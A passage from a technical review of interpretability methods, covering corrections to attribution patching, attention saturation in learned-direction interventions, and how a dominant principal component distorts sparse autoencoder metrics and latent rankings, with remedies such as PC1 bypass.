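where $a'_{ij}$ are the recomputed weights and $m$ is the output measure. In the example above, this replaces the predicted 0.025 with the true rise of 0.42. For all queries and keys together, the recomputation takes less work than two extra runs of the model.

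They also found a second kind of miss, unrelated to attention weights. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking. Self-repair by later heads and MLPs creates such opposing effects. To catch these cases, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They call the method with both corrections AtP\*.

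Kramár and colleagues measure the gain by the number of runs needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects, and report it as curves instead of a single percentage. In the 12-billion-parameter model, on the prompts about countries, recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention components. Blocking gradients also improved the estimates for some neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated, but it needs an extra backward pass for each layer and helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts.

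Ordinary attribution patching already did better than the alternatives tested, even though it missed many queries and keys. The components that AtP\* still missed were a small minority. This is more reassuring for a researcher who wants most of a circuit than for one who claims to have found all of it. The tests used only a few sets of prompts.

### Second-order corrections

Recomputing the softmax corrects only the attention step that reads the patched query or key. Later heads and MLPs can also respond in a curved way, as Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, point out. They add the next term of the Taylor series,

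$$\Delta m \approx \delta \cdot \nabla m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output measure. One extra backward pass computes this term without building $H$. A more expensive version divides $\delta$ into several equal steps and recalculates both terms at the start of each.

For the head with a weight of 0.005, one second-order step predicts a rise of 0.086, which is closer than the gradient's 0.025 but still far below the true rise of 0.42. Five steps predict 0.41. A single second-order step can be less accurate than the gradient. If the weight starts at 0.1 and the score rises by 5, the true rise in weight is 0.84. The gradient predicts 0.45 and the second-order formula predicts 1.35, which would put the weight above 1.

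Zhang and Wang tested the method on 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the tasks, the model chooses between names, picks a number greater than the one in the prompt, or recalls a fact. For the five components with the largest true effects, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimated effects and divided by the range of the true effects. The table shows a selection of these errors, in percent.

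| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, numbers | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for names and numbers, except on Pythia-410M, where a single step overshoots badly. It also changes which heads look important on GPT-2's name task. One head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and so ranks the head 27th. The correction moves it up to 12th.

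The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along the whole path from one activation to the other, should give the exact effect if the steps are small enough. On Gemma-2-2B's factual task, integrated gradients with ten steps has an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction. Both methods approximate the same exact value, and they agree with each other but not with the measured effect, so curvature is probably not the reason for the remaining error. A mismatch between the estimated and the measured intervention would be a better explanation, and it would mean that we could learn little about either method from these rows.

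Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the network downstream, not in the nonlinearity next to the patched component. For MLP neurons, they found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They treat LayerNorm as nearly linear in normal operation, which fits the result of Baroni and colleagues. But Zhang and Wang's correction differentiates through both LayerNorm and softmax, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the error. They also left AtP\* out of the comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail.

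They also offer a warning sign, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the linear estimate. For the head with a weight of 0.005, this ratio is 2.5. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and about a third of the flagged components had errors that large.

Large errors may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components account for 80% of the test error on GPT-2. Its method actually patches a small number of components and uses the errors measured there to correct the other estimates. If errors are this concentrated in other models too, a few exact measurements might be more useful than a better formula for every component.

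### Learned directions that wake an idle head

Saturation can also mislead methods that run real interventions. In distributed alignment search, a researcher copies only the part of an activation along a trained direction from a second prompt's run into the first prompt's run. The direction is trained so that this copying moves the output towards the second prompt's answer. Copying along the direction often changes the output more than copying the whole activation does, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the direction isolates the relevant concept.

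Tanyel and Ayvaz show how attention can produce such a result. A weight $\alpha$ that is close to zero becomes large only when its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 5.3 for a weight of 0.005. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, and $\delta$ the difference between the two runs' activations. To first order, copying the whole activation raises the score by $g \cdot \delta$. Copying along the best single direction raises it by

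$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(g \cdot \delta + \|g\|\,\|\delta\|\big).$$

If the head reads none of the difference $\delta$, then $g \cdot \delta = 0$, and copying all of $\delta$ leaves the head idle, with an attention weight of 0.005. But if $\|g\|\,\|\delta\| = 12$, copying only the component of $\delta$ along the direction halfway between $g$ and $\delta$ raises the score by 6 and the weight to 0.67.

In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole activation at the verb of a movie review moved the answer by 9% of the effect of exchanging the entire review, while copying along the learned direction moved it by 86%. Holding all later attention weights at their original values reduced the learned direction's effect to 9%. Across 18,221 locations in six small models, holding attention fixed removed 39% of the learned directions' total effect, but only 10% of the effect of copying whole activations.

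These figures include every change in attention, whether or not the weight was near zero. In the Qwen example, attention hardly changed in the first layer that reads the verb and rose only in a later layer, which the formula doesn't cover. The formula was also no better than simple quantities, such as the size of $\delta$, at predicting where attention would matter. Saturation is a proven way for a learned direction to exceed a full copy, but its share of the measured excess is unknown.

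A gradient can make an idle head look irrelevant, and a learned direction can make the head look important on prompts where the model doesn't use it. Copying the whole activation avoids both errors because it doesn't require a linear estimate or training.

### Why compiled models give the wrong answer

Tracr's compiled models have no normalization, so they can't reveal errors in direct logit attribution. Their saturated attention can reveal errors in attribution patching, but only in some programs.

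In `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of "x" tokens so far, the second attention layer averages over all previous positions, whatever the tokens are. Replacing the marks that record each "x" therefore never changes an attention weight, and the answer is a linear function of the marks, so attribution patching would get a perfect score for them.

A program that selects tokens by their content gives the opposite result. When Tracr builds a head that falls back on BOS, a token that fails the condition scores 50 below BOS and has an attention weight of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. If a patch makes the token qualify, its score rises by 100 and it receives nearly all the attention. The gradient predicts that the weight will rise by only about $2 \times 10^{-20}$, while recomputing the softmax gives the correct weight.

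The second-order correction fails even with five steps. Each step now covers a score range of 20, and almost all of the change happens between two slope measurements. The estimate is 0.002, while the correct value is 1. The same five steps gave 0.41 instead of 0.42 for the head with a weight of 0.005. A researcher who used compiled models to choose between corrections could therefore reject one that works well on trained weights.

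There is less need to take this risk with attribution patching. A compiled model is useful when the right answer is otherwise unknown, but attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch, which researchers can measure in the trained model by running the patch. Kramár and colleagues tested their corrections this way, as did Zhang and Wang. A compiled model can still help check whether the components with the largest patching effects are the ones that carry out the program.

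## Tests on sparse autoencoders, with and without the dominant direction

An SAE learns by reducing squared error, so PC1, which carries most of the variance in the middle layers of many language models, influences its training most. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same activations with and without PC1 and found that it distorts both the usual reconstruction score and the ranking of latents by importance. These measurements come from a single recent preprint, and other groups still need to confirm them. The distortion of the score is the most certain finding because it follows mostly from algebra.

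### The experiment

Delisle and Tan used ten models: GPT-2 small, four Pythia models, two Llama models, two Gemma models and Qwen-2.5-7B. They recorded five million activations from each model's middle layer on Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. They then trained TopK SAEs with four times as many latents as activation dimensions and 64 latents active at once. For most models, they trained five SAEs from different random seeds.

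They ranked the latents by importance. To measure it, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, set one latent to zero and recorded how much the model's loss rose. They also checked whether each latent recurs in an SAE trained from another seed, counting it as recurring if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other SAE. If the latents reflect the model and not chance differences between SAE training runs, the important ones should recur more often than the rest.

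The table gives results for nine models. The last column is for SAEs trained with PC1 removed. The table omits Llama-3.1-70B, which has only two seeds.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | All latents that recur | Top 50 that recur | Top 50 that recur, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
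| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 62% | 4% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 49% | 13% | 83% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 47% | 47.5% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 58% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

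### The dominance factor

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so that less than 0.3% of their reconstruction error lay along it. Dropping the PC1 term from the formula for total FVU gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

Delisle and Tan call $1/(1-w_1)$ the dominance factor. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 carries 99.888% of the variance, so the factor is $1/0.00112 \approx 893$. The total FVU is 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. Multiplying 0.00037 by 893 gives a content FVU of 0.33, which matches the directly measured value of 33.0%. In SynthSAEBench, where no single feature carries more than about 1% of the variance, the factor would be close to 1.01.

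By total FVU, the Qwen SAE looks 180 times better than the Gemma-2-9B SAE, but its content FVU is the highest in the table. Comparisons between SAEs for the same model are more reliable. If two SAEs both reconstruct PC1 well and are tested on the same tokens, their total and content FVU differ by the same factor, so both measures rank them in the same order.

The length of the test passages also affects total FVU. Delisle and Tan tested a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of different lengths. Its total FVU was 2.4% on passages of 128 tokens and 11.9% on passages of 2,049 tokens, so it seemed five times worse on the long passages. Its content FVU was slightly better on the long passages, at 17.8% compared with 19.4%. First tokens make up a smaller share of long passages, and PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33%.

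The SAEs learn more than PC1, even though their content FVU is high. As a baseline, Delisle and Tan rebuilt each token's content from the 64 principal components with the largest values on that token. This left 36% of the content variance unexplained in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen, while the SAEs left 14% and 32% unexplained on the same data.

### Important latents that don't recur

In GPT-2, an average of about 47 of the 50 most important latents have no counterpart in another SAE, whereas about 27 would be expected if the 50 were chosen at random. Qwen and the three larger Pythia models give similar results, and the two Llama models show a weaker form of this pattern. But in the Gemma models, the most important latents have counterparts much more often than the other latents do.

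In models where PC1 carries more variance, the top latents recur less often, with a correlation of -0.93 across the ten models. This correlation is weak evidence that PC1 is responsible, because ten models from five families are a small sample and Gemma differs from the others in many ways. The experiments that remove PC1 are much stronger evidence. The percentages also depend on how the latents are ranked. In Llama-3.1-8B, 39.5% of the top 50 recur when the ranking covers all latents in regular use, but 56% recur in a comparison that ranked only the 1,500 latents with the largest activations.

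The problem is confined to the very top of the ranking. Of GPT-2's 300 most important latents, 60% recur, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. But researchers who trace circuits through SAE latents often start from the top of such a ranking, so they would see mostly unreliable latents.

### How several latents share PC1

Delisle and Tan's explanation is that several latents can rebuild PC1 together, in many different combinations. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1, and suppose that a token's activation is $3{,}000\,v$. A single latent pointing along $v$ with a value of 3,000 would rebuild it exactly. Two latents could do so as well, with the directions

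$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}u, \qquad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}v - \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. If both have a value of 3,000, their components along $v$ add up to 3,000 and their components along $u$ cancel.

TopK training does not favor either solution, since both are exact and use few latents, nor does it favor a particular $u$. If an SAE trained from another seed uses a different direction in place of $u$, perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$, its latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with $d_1$ and $d_2$, so neither latent recurs. Delisle and Tan call latents that divide up PC1 in this way "tiles".

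Tiles also look more important than they are. If a researcher deletes the first latent, the reconstruction loses half of PC1 and gains a component of about -2,600 along $u$, where the original activation had none. The model's loss may rise sharply even if $u$ doesn't represent anything in the model. Deleting both latents would remove PC1 but leave no error along $u$.

Each of the ten models has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in regular use. At most 2.6% of the tiles recur. Latents less aligned with PC1 recur at the normal rate, and the few that point almost exactly along PC1 recur in every run. The tiles account for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total importance, with the lowest figures in the Gemma models.

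On tokens with very long activation vectors, about 63 of the 64 active latents in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen are at least slightly aligned with PC1. When Delisle and Tan allowed only 32 active latents in GPT-2, the SAEs had about 35 tiles instead of 65. Doubling the dictionary size barely changed the number of tiles. It therefore seems to depend on how many latents can be active at once, although it rose only to about 70 with 128 active latents.

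To test whether cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan deleted only the part of each top latent's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still caused 97% of the original damage in GPT-2, 92% in Qwen and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B. They also measured the cancellation directly by dividing the sum of the squared lengths of these perpendicular parts by the squared length of their sum. The ratio is about 1 when nothing cancels, and it was about 1 for random sets of latents. For latents aligned with PC1, it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen.

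A less drastic edit than setting a latent to zero can avoid part of the problem. Delisle and Tan also replaced each active value with another value that the same latent takes when it is active. By this measure, 83% of the top 50 recur in GPT-2 and 96.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, even with PC1 present, but only 27.5% recur in Pythia-1.4B. The massive activations in GPT-2 and Llama are mostly on the first token and hardly vary, so the replacement values are probably close to the originals and preserve the cancellation.

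### A charge on the size of latents

In the example, the single latent needs a value of 3,000, whereas the two tiles need values that total 6,000. TopK training doesn't penalize the larger total. If this is why tiles form, adding a penalty $\beta\sum|f_j|$ on the size of the latents should make the important latents recur.

With $\beta = 0.3$, the share of GPT-2's top 50 that recur rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active latents barely changed, from 64.0 to 63.5, and content FVU stayed at 13.9%. In Pythia-1.4B, a penalty of 0.1 raised the share from 10% to 94%.

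If the penalty worked by leading the SAE to use a single aligned latent, partly aligned latents should have disappeared. Instead, their number in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred. The penalty makes separate runs converge on a solution, but not one that uses a single aligned latent. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds, the same penalty of 0.3 left almost no latents active, and the SAEs explained none of the content. Anyone using this remedy will therefore have to tune it.

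Initializing one latent along PC1 also helped. In GPT-2, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5% to 68%. But content FVU rose from 14.9% to 16.5%, meaning the SAEs reconstructed everything else less accurately.

The size penalty also helps explain the differences between types of SAE. The table shows how many of the top 50 latents recur when the ranking covers the 1,500 latents with the largest activations. ReLU SAEs are the older design, with a penalty on size. JumpReLU SAEs set each latent to zero below a threshold, and Gated SAEs calculate separately whether a latent is active and how large it is.

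| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76% | 79% | 97% |

Gated SAEs allow a more precise test, because their usual penalty doesn't act on the parameters that only set a latent's size. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty that updated only those parameters, the share in GPT-2 rose from 11% to 89%. When the same penalty updated only the weights used in both calculations, the share was 10%. This is good evidence that the missing penalty on size causes the problem in Gated SAEs. The results are also sensitive to tuning. In Pythia-6.9B, the share rose from 15% to 77% when the coefficient of the usual penalty went from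 7 to 8.

Returning to the older design would have drawbacks. Gao and colleagues found that its penalty shrinks the latents towards zero and that TopK SAEs reconstruct activations better with the same number of active latents.

### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan's main remedy, PC1 bypass, leaves the size of the latents alone and removes PC1 from the SAE's input. Let $x$ be an activation after subtracting the mean. The SAE trains on

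$$x_{\perp} = x - (v \cdot x)\,v,$$

and at the end the researcher adds $(v \cdot x)\,v$ and the mean to its output. The language model still receives the PC1 component that it needs, but no latent has to represent it.

Bypass makes the top latents recur and also improves the reconstruction. It cuts content FVU by 34% in Qwen (from 33.0% to 21.8%) and by 1% to 5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstructions raises its loss by 0.065 nats with bypass and 0.115 nats without. In the other models, bypass reduces this increase by 1% to 11%.

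These comparisons slightly favour bypass, which stores one extra number for each token. When Delisle and Tan compensated by allowing only 63 active latents, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement in content FVU, and three other models kept 68% to 80%. Without bypass, almost every active latent is used to rebuild PC1 on a few tokens, so freeing those latents must account for part of the gain. But it can't account for all of it, because 84% of the improvement in GPT-2 is on ordinary tokens.

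Bypass requires training a new SAE. For an existing one, researchers can leave out of the ranking any latent whose direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with PC1. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents in regular use, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the rule excludes a group of latents that rarely recur.

A better test of the new ranking is whether the latents it finds are useful in a separate task. Delisle and Tan took sentences in which the model must choose between "is" and "are". They selected five latents from each top 50 and replaced their values with those from a sentence whose subject has the other grammatical number. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, this never changed the verb as intended with the original rankings. Leaving out PC1-aligned latents raised the success rate to 9%, 32% and 4% respectively, and bypass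 gave similar figures. About 64% of the edits worked in Gemma-2-2B and none worked in Pythia-160M, whichever ranking was used. The corrected rankings are more useful in some of the affected models, but most edits still fail in GPT-2 and Qwen.

The same remedy works for crosscoders, which are dictionaries learned from two sets of activations at once. Delisle and Tan trained them on several pairs of sets, including pairs from two layers of Pythia-1.4B and from two stages of its training. Only 3% to 4% of the top 50 latents recurred with PC1 left in, compared with 83% to 93% when it was removed from both sets. Removing a random direction instead did not help.

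Whitening, a broader treatment, rescales the activations along their principal components so that their variances are more equal. In Qwen it reduced content error by 39%, about as much as bypass, and did almost the same damage to the model's predictions. But total error was 2.4 times as high as for the standard SAE, because whitening makes errors along PC1 count for much less in training. In GPT-2, whitening slightly increased the damage to the model's predictions, so it isn't a general improvement.

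### What stays the same without PC1

In Delisle and Tan's four text-classification tasks, removing PC1 hardly affected the accuracy of probes on SAE latents, even though each probe could use only 20 latents. Ordinary probes trained directly on GPT-2's activations scored 80.0% on average with or without PC1, and 38% with PC1 alone. PC1 therefore seems to carry little of the information these tasks need, and the standard SAEs already had latents for most of that information.

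The effect of bypass on interpretability is mixed. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe a latent from example texts and another predict from the description where the latent fires. For GPT-2's 100 most important latents, bypass raised the average AUC from 0.47 to 0.73 with one pairing of models, but only from 0.67 to 0.72 when the models swapped roles. The average also rose in the Pythia models and Qwen, but it fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. The fall in Llama may not be a real loss, because its tiles fire almost only on the BOS token, which a model would easily predict from a description that mentions the start of the text.

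Bypassing PC1 also does little to make the dictionary as a whole more stable across seeds. Only 44% to 68% of all latents recur, with or without PC1. Researchers already knew that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents. Tiles make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so most of this instability must have other causes.

The problem also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 latents recur without any repair. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share rises from 10% after the first layer to 93% after the fourth, then falls towards the end. In three copies of the model with random weights, PC1's share is about 4% to 5% in every layer. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the dominant direction, and an untrained network would be a poor testbed for its effects.

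### Leaving out the tokens responsible

In some models, the simplest way to avoid a dominant PC1 is to discard the first token of each text. In GPT-2, this reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4%, and the figures for Llama-3.1-8B are almost identical. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share only falls from 99.9% to 99.7%.

The difference comes from where the massive activations occur. First tokens make up about 1.3% of Delisle and Tan's data. In GPT-2, 1.4% of tokens have exceptionally long activation vectors, so nearly all of them could be first tokens. In Qwen it is 1.9%, which means that some must come later in the text. A few are enough to keep PC1 dominant. Suppose ordinary activations have 768 coordinates that each vary by about 1, and 0.5% of tokens also have a value of 3,000 along one direction. The variance along that direction is about

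$$0.005 \times 0.995 \times 3000^2 \approx 45{,}000,$$

compared with 768 for everything else, so it still carries 98% of the total.

Even in Llama, discarding the first token works only if the text begins with BOS. Without BOS, discarding it lowers PC1's share only from 98% to 91%. In Gemma-2-2B, dropping the first position from passages of up to 512 tokens left the share at 71%, while dropping all special tokens reduced it to 12%. This is probably because the software had put padding before BOS, so the first position didn't contain BOS. Researchers should therefore check which tokens they have removed.

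Some developers of public SAEs already exclude such tokens. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens when they trained SAEs for Gemma 2, and left out special tokens when they calculated reconstruction scores. Delisle and Tan found that content FVU is usually about 1.05 times total FVU for these SAEs, though the ratio is 1.6 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3, the median ratio is 2.1 even though its SAEs exclude the same tokens. This fits Owen and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 has massive activations with or without BOS.

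Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, was trained without extremely long activation vectors, but its developers did not specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on Qwen3-8B. In layers 7 and 18, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the tokens, or roughly one per 128-token passage, and the ratio of content to total FVU fell from 92–220 to about 1.03. In layer 30, the highest cutoff removed nothing and PC1 still accounted for 75% of the variance, so the choice of cutoff can matter.

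An SAE trained without these tokens never learns to reconstruct them. Measured over all tokens in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Qwen Scope's reconstructions are worse than predicting the average activation. Delisle and Tan also trained their own SAEs for GPT-2 without the longest vectors. When they replaced the activations on all tokens with these SAEs' reconstructions, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAEs. Researchers who run a model with such an SAE should therefore keep the original activations on the excluded tokens.

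### Scaling every activation to the same length

Gao and colleagues kept the first tokens but subtracted the mean of each activation vector's coordinates from that vector and scaled the result to length one. Delisle and Tan found that this preprocessing makes the reconstruction score much more informative. For one of Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, content FVU is 10.9 times total FVU in the original units but 1.03 times total FVU after scaling.

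Scaling doesn't solve the problem within a single token. In most layers of GPT-2, the vector at the first position is more than ten times as long as the others. Gao and colleagues' SAEs reconstructed it with extremely low normalized error, but putting the reconstructions into the model worsened its predictions more at the first position than at other positions.

The first token's large component along the dominant direction seems to mainly help later tokens, which attend to the first one, and to do little for the prediction at the first position. That prediction would then depend on the small remainder of the vector. If the large component makes up 99.9% of the vector's squared length, an SAE can lose the entire remainder and still have an error of only 0.1%. Scaling the vector doesn't change this proportion, because it multiplies both parts by the same factor.

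Delisle and Tan's own tests also suggest that scaling improves the score more than it improves the SAE. Training on activations scaled to length one left GPT-2's content FVU almost unchanged, at 13.8% compared with 13.7% without scaling. In Qwen-2.5-7B, subtracting the average coordinate and then scaling worsened content FVU from 32% to 47%.

### Choosing latents by direction

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) changed how the SAE's latents are selected. Selection normally depends on inner products, which grow in proportion to the activation's length. In a BatchTopK SAE, long activations can therefore use latent slots that would otherwise go to short ones in the same batch.

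Their score is based on the cosine instead:

$$s_i = e^{b}\,\|x\|^{p}\cos(x, w_i) + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ reads, $x$ is the activation minus the SAE's fixed offset, and $b$, $b_i$ and $p$ are learned. With $p = 1$ the score behaves like the usual inner product, and with $p = 0$ the length has no effect. Training on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B led to a $p$ of about 0.26. An activation 100 times as long then scores only about three times as high, apart from the constant $b_i$.

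The new SAEs explained 77% of the variance, the same as the standard ones. When a probe could use only the best latent, its average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 66.7% with the standard SAEs to 80.8% with the new ones. A version in which each latent learns its own $p$ reached 81.3%. The standard SAEs did better on sentiment, where the length of the vector may carry useful information. Automatic descriptions were no better for the new latents, with about 20% judged interpretable in all three versions.

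The length of an activation vector seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of activations between random tokens, the predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths. They argue that length shouldn't matter because each layer normalizes its input. It can still have some effect, because each layer adds its output to the original vector, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

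It is harder to tell how much of Naihin and Stambler's result comes from massive activations. They report that the standard SAE's reconstructions of the longest quarter of activations were 9.5 times as long as the originals. Errors that large would have pulled the overall score far below 77% if both figures covered the same tokens in the same way, so the two calculations must differ. Delisle and Tan found no comparable gain in probing accuracy from removing PC1. With a single latent, accuracy changed by between -2.6 and +1.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Naihin and Stambler used a different model, larger dictionaries and 100 times as much training data, so the results don't contradict each other. But their improvement may come more from differences in length among ordinary tokens' activations than from the few massive activations.

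### A vision model with registers

All of these repairs leave the language model unchanged, but research on vision transformers offers a way to change the model itself. Vision transformers process an image as a grid of patches. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues found that some of them store intermediate results in background patches, which gives those patches very long vectors. They trained models with extra tokens, called registers, to hold these results instead. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues added a register to an already trained model by redirecting the neurons that produce the long vectors.

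Delisle and Tan tried both on DINOv2-base, a vision model with a dominant first principal component. They trained BatchTopK SAEs only on the image patches, not on the registers.

| Version | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | All latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| Original model, PC1 bypass | 96.2% | 1.3% | 33.3% | 16.6% |
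| Added register, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 8.5% | 34.9% | 25.3% |
| Added register, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 41.5% | 42.9% | 13.8% |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |

The SAEs for models with registers seem more than 30 times worse than the SAE for the original model when measured by total FVU, but only about a quarter worse by content FVU. The version with two redirected neurons falls in between, and its ratio of content to total FVU is 4.1, exactly as the dominance factor predicts. These results show that total FVU is also distorted outside language models, and that the distortion shrinks as the massive activations do.

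The repair works less well here than in language models. Bypass barely improves content FVU, and fewer latents recur with it than without it. One possible reason is that many latents in the original SAEs match mainly because they share a large PC1 component. The SAEs trained on patches from only 512 images, so a larger experiment might give a different result.

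## Synthetic and real results compared, and the missing structure added

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that results on SynthSAEBench carry over to language models, based on a comparison of synthetic and real results. Similar comparisons exist for circuit-discovery methods. These comparisons support some negative conclusions, but they don't show how well a method works when massive activations are present.

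### Five patterns that reappear

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs of five designs, each on 200 million synthetic activations. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, too few to represent all 16,384 features. They measured feature recovery with two scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true direction and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The F1 score measures how well a latent detects its closest feature by combining precision, the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is active, with recall, the share of the feature's firings that the latent detects.

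Five patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs for language models reappeared:

- Matryoshka SAEs, which have to rebuild the activation from several nested parts of the dictionary, recovered features best but reconstructed activations poorly.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, reconstructed best but recovered features poorly.
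- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed almost equally well.
- Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision.
- Latents were worse detectors than supervised probes. The best SAEs had an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for logistic regression on the activations.

Matching Pursuit SAEs seem to behave this way because they use the overlap between features to improve their reconstructions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap in their synthetic data by packing the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Nobody could have found this on a language model, because its true features are unknown.

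The agreement is reasonable evidence that the benchmark reproduces some of the difficulties of real activations. But researchers knew all five patterns beforehand, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, since a design that fails on such favourable data is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing would then be necessary for working on a language model, but not sufficient. However, whether failure is informative depends on the settings of the synthetic data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a second dataset, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active at a time on average. When all features fired equally often, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK SAEs recovered only three features. With more realistic firing rates, TopK recovered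 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered between 7% and 9%. Matryoshka, the best design on SynthSAEBench, was among the worst here. Applied to this dataset, the lower-bound argument would rule out three of the most widely used designs. It seems more likely that the features are packed too tightly for the dataset to serve as a lower bound.

The rankings also change when features vary more in strength. In that version of SynthSAEBench, the older ReLU design with a penalty on the size of the latents had the highest MCC. This variation is still far from a massive activation, but the result suggests that the benchmark's ranking depends on how activation sizes are distributed.

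The benchmark could therefore undervalue designs that cope well with massive activations. For example, its scores don't reflect the ReLU design's ability to keep GPT-2's most important latents stable across seeds. PC1 bypass would also look useless on SynthSAEBench, since it would remove about 1% of the variance, probably including much of an ordinary frequent feature. Similarly, in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 is weak, Delisle and Tan found that bypass reduced the share of recurring top latents from 96% to 92%.

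### Testing the metrics on a perfect SAE

SynthSAEBench can also test the metrics used to compare SAEs on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the benchmark's data and added an "oracle" whose latents are the first 4,096 true features with their exact values. A good metric should give the oracle the highest score and rank the other SAEs roughly by how well they recover the features.

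Chanin tested three metrics from SAEBench, a widely used collection:

- Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can classify inputs.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents most important to one probe and checks whether that probe suffers more than related ones.
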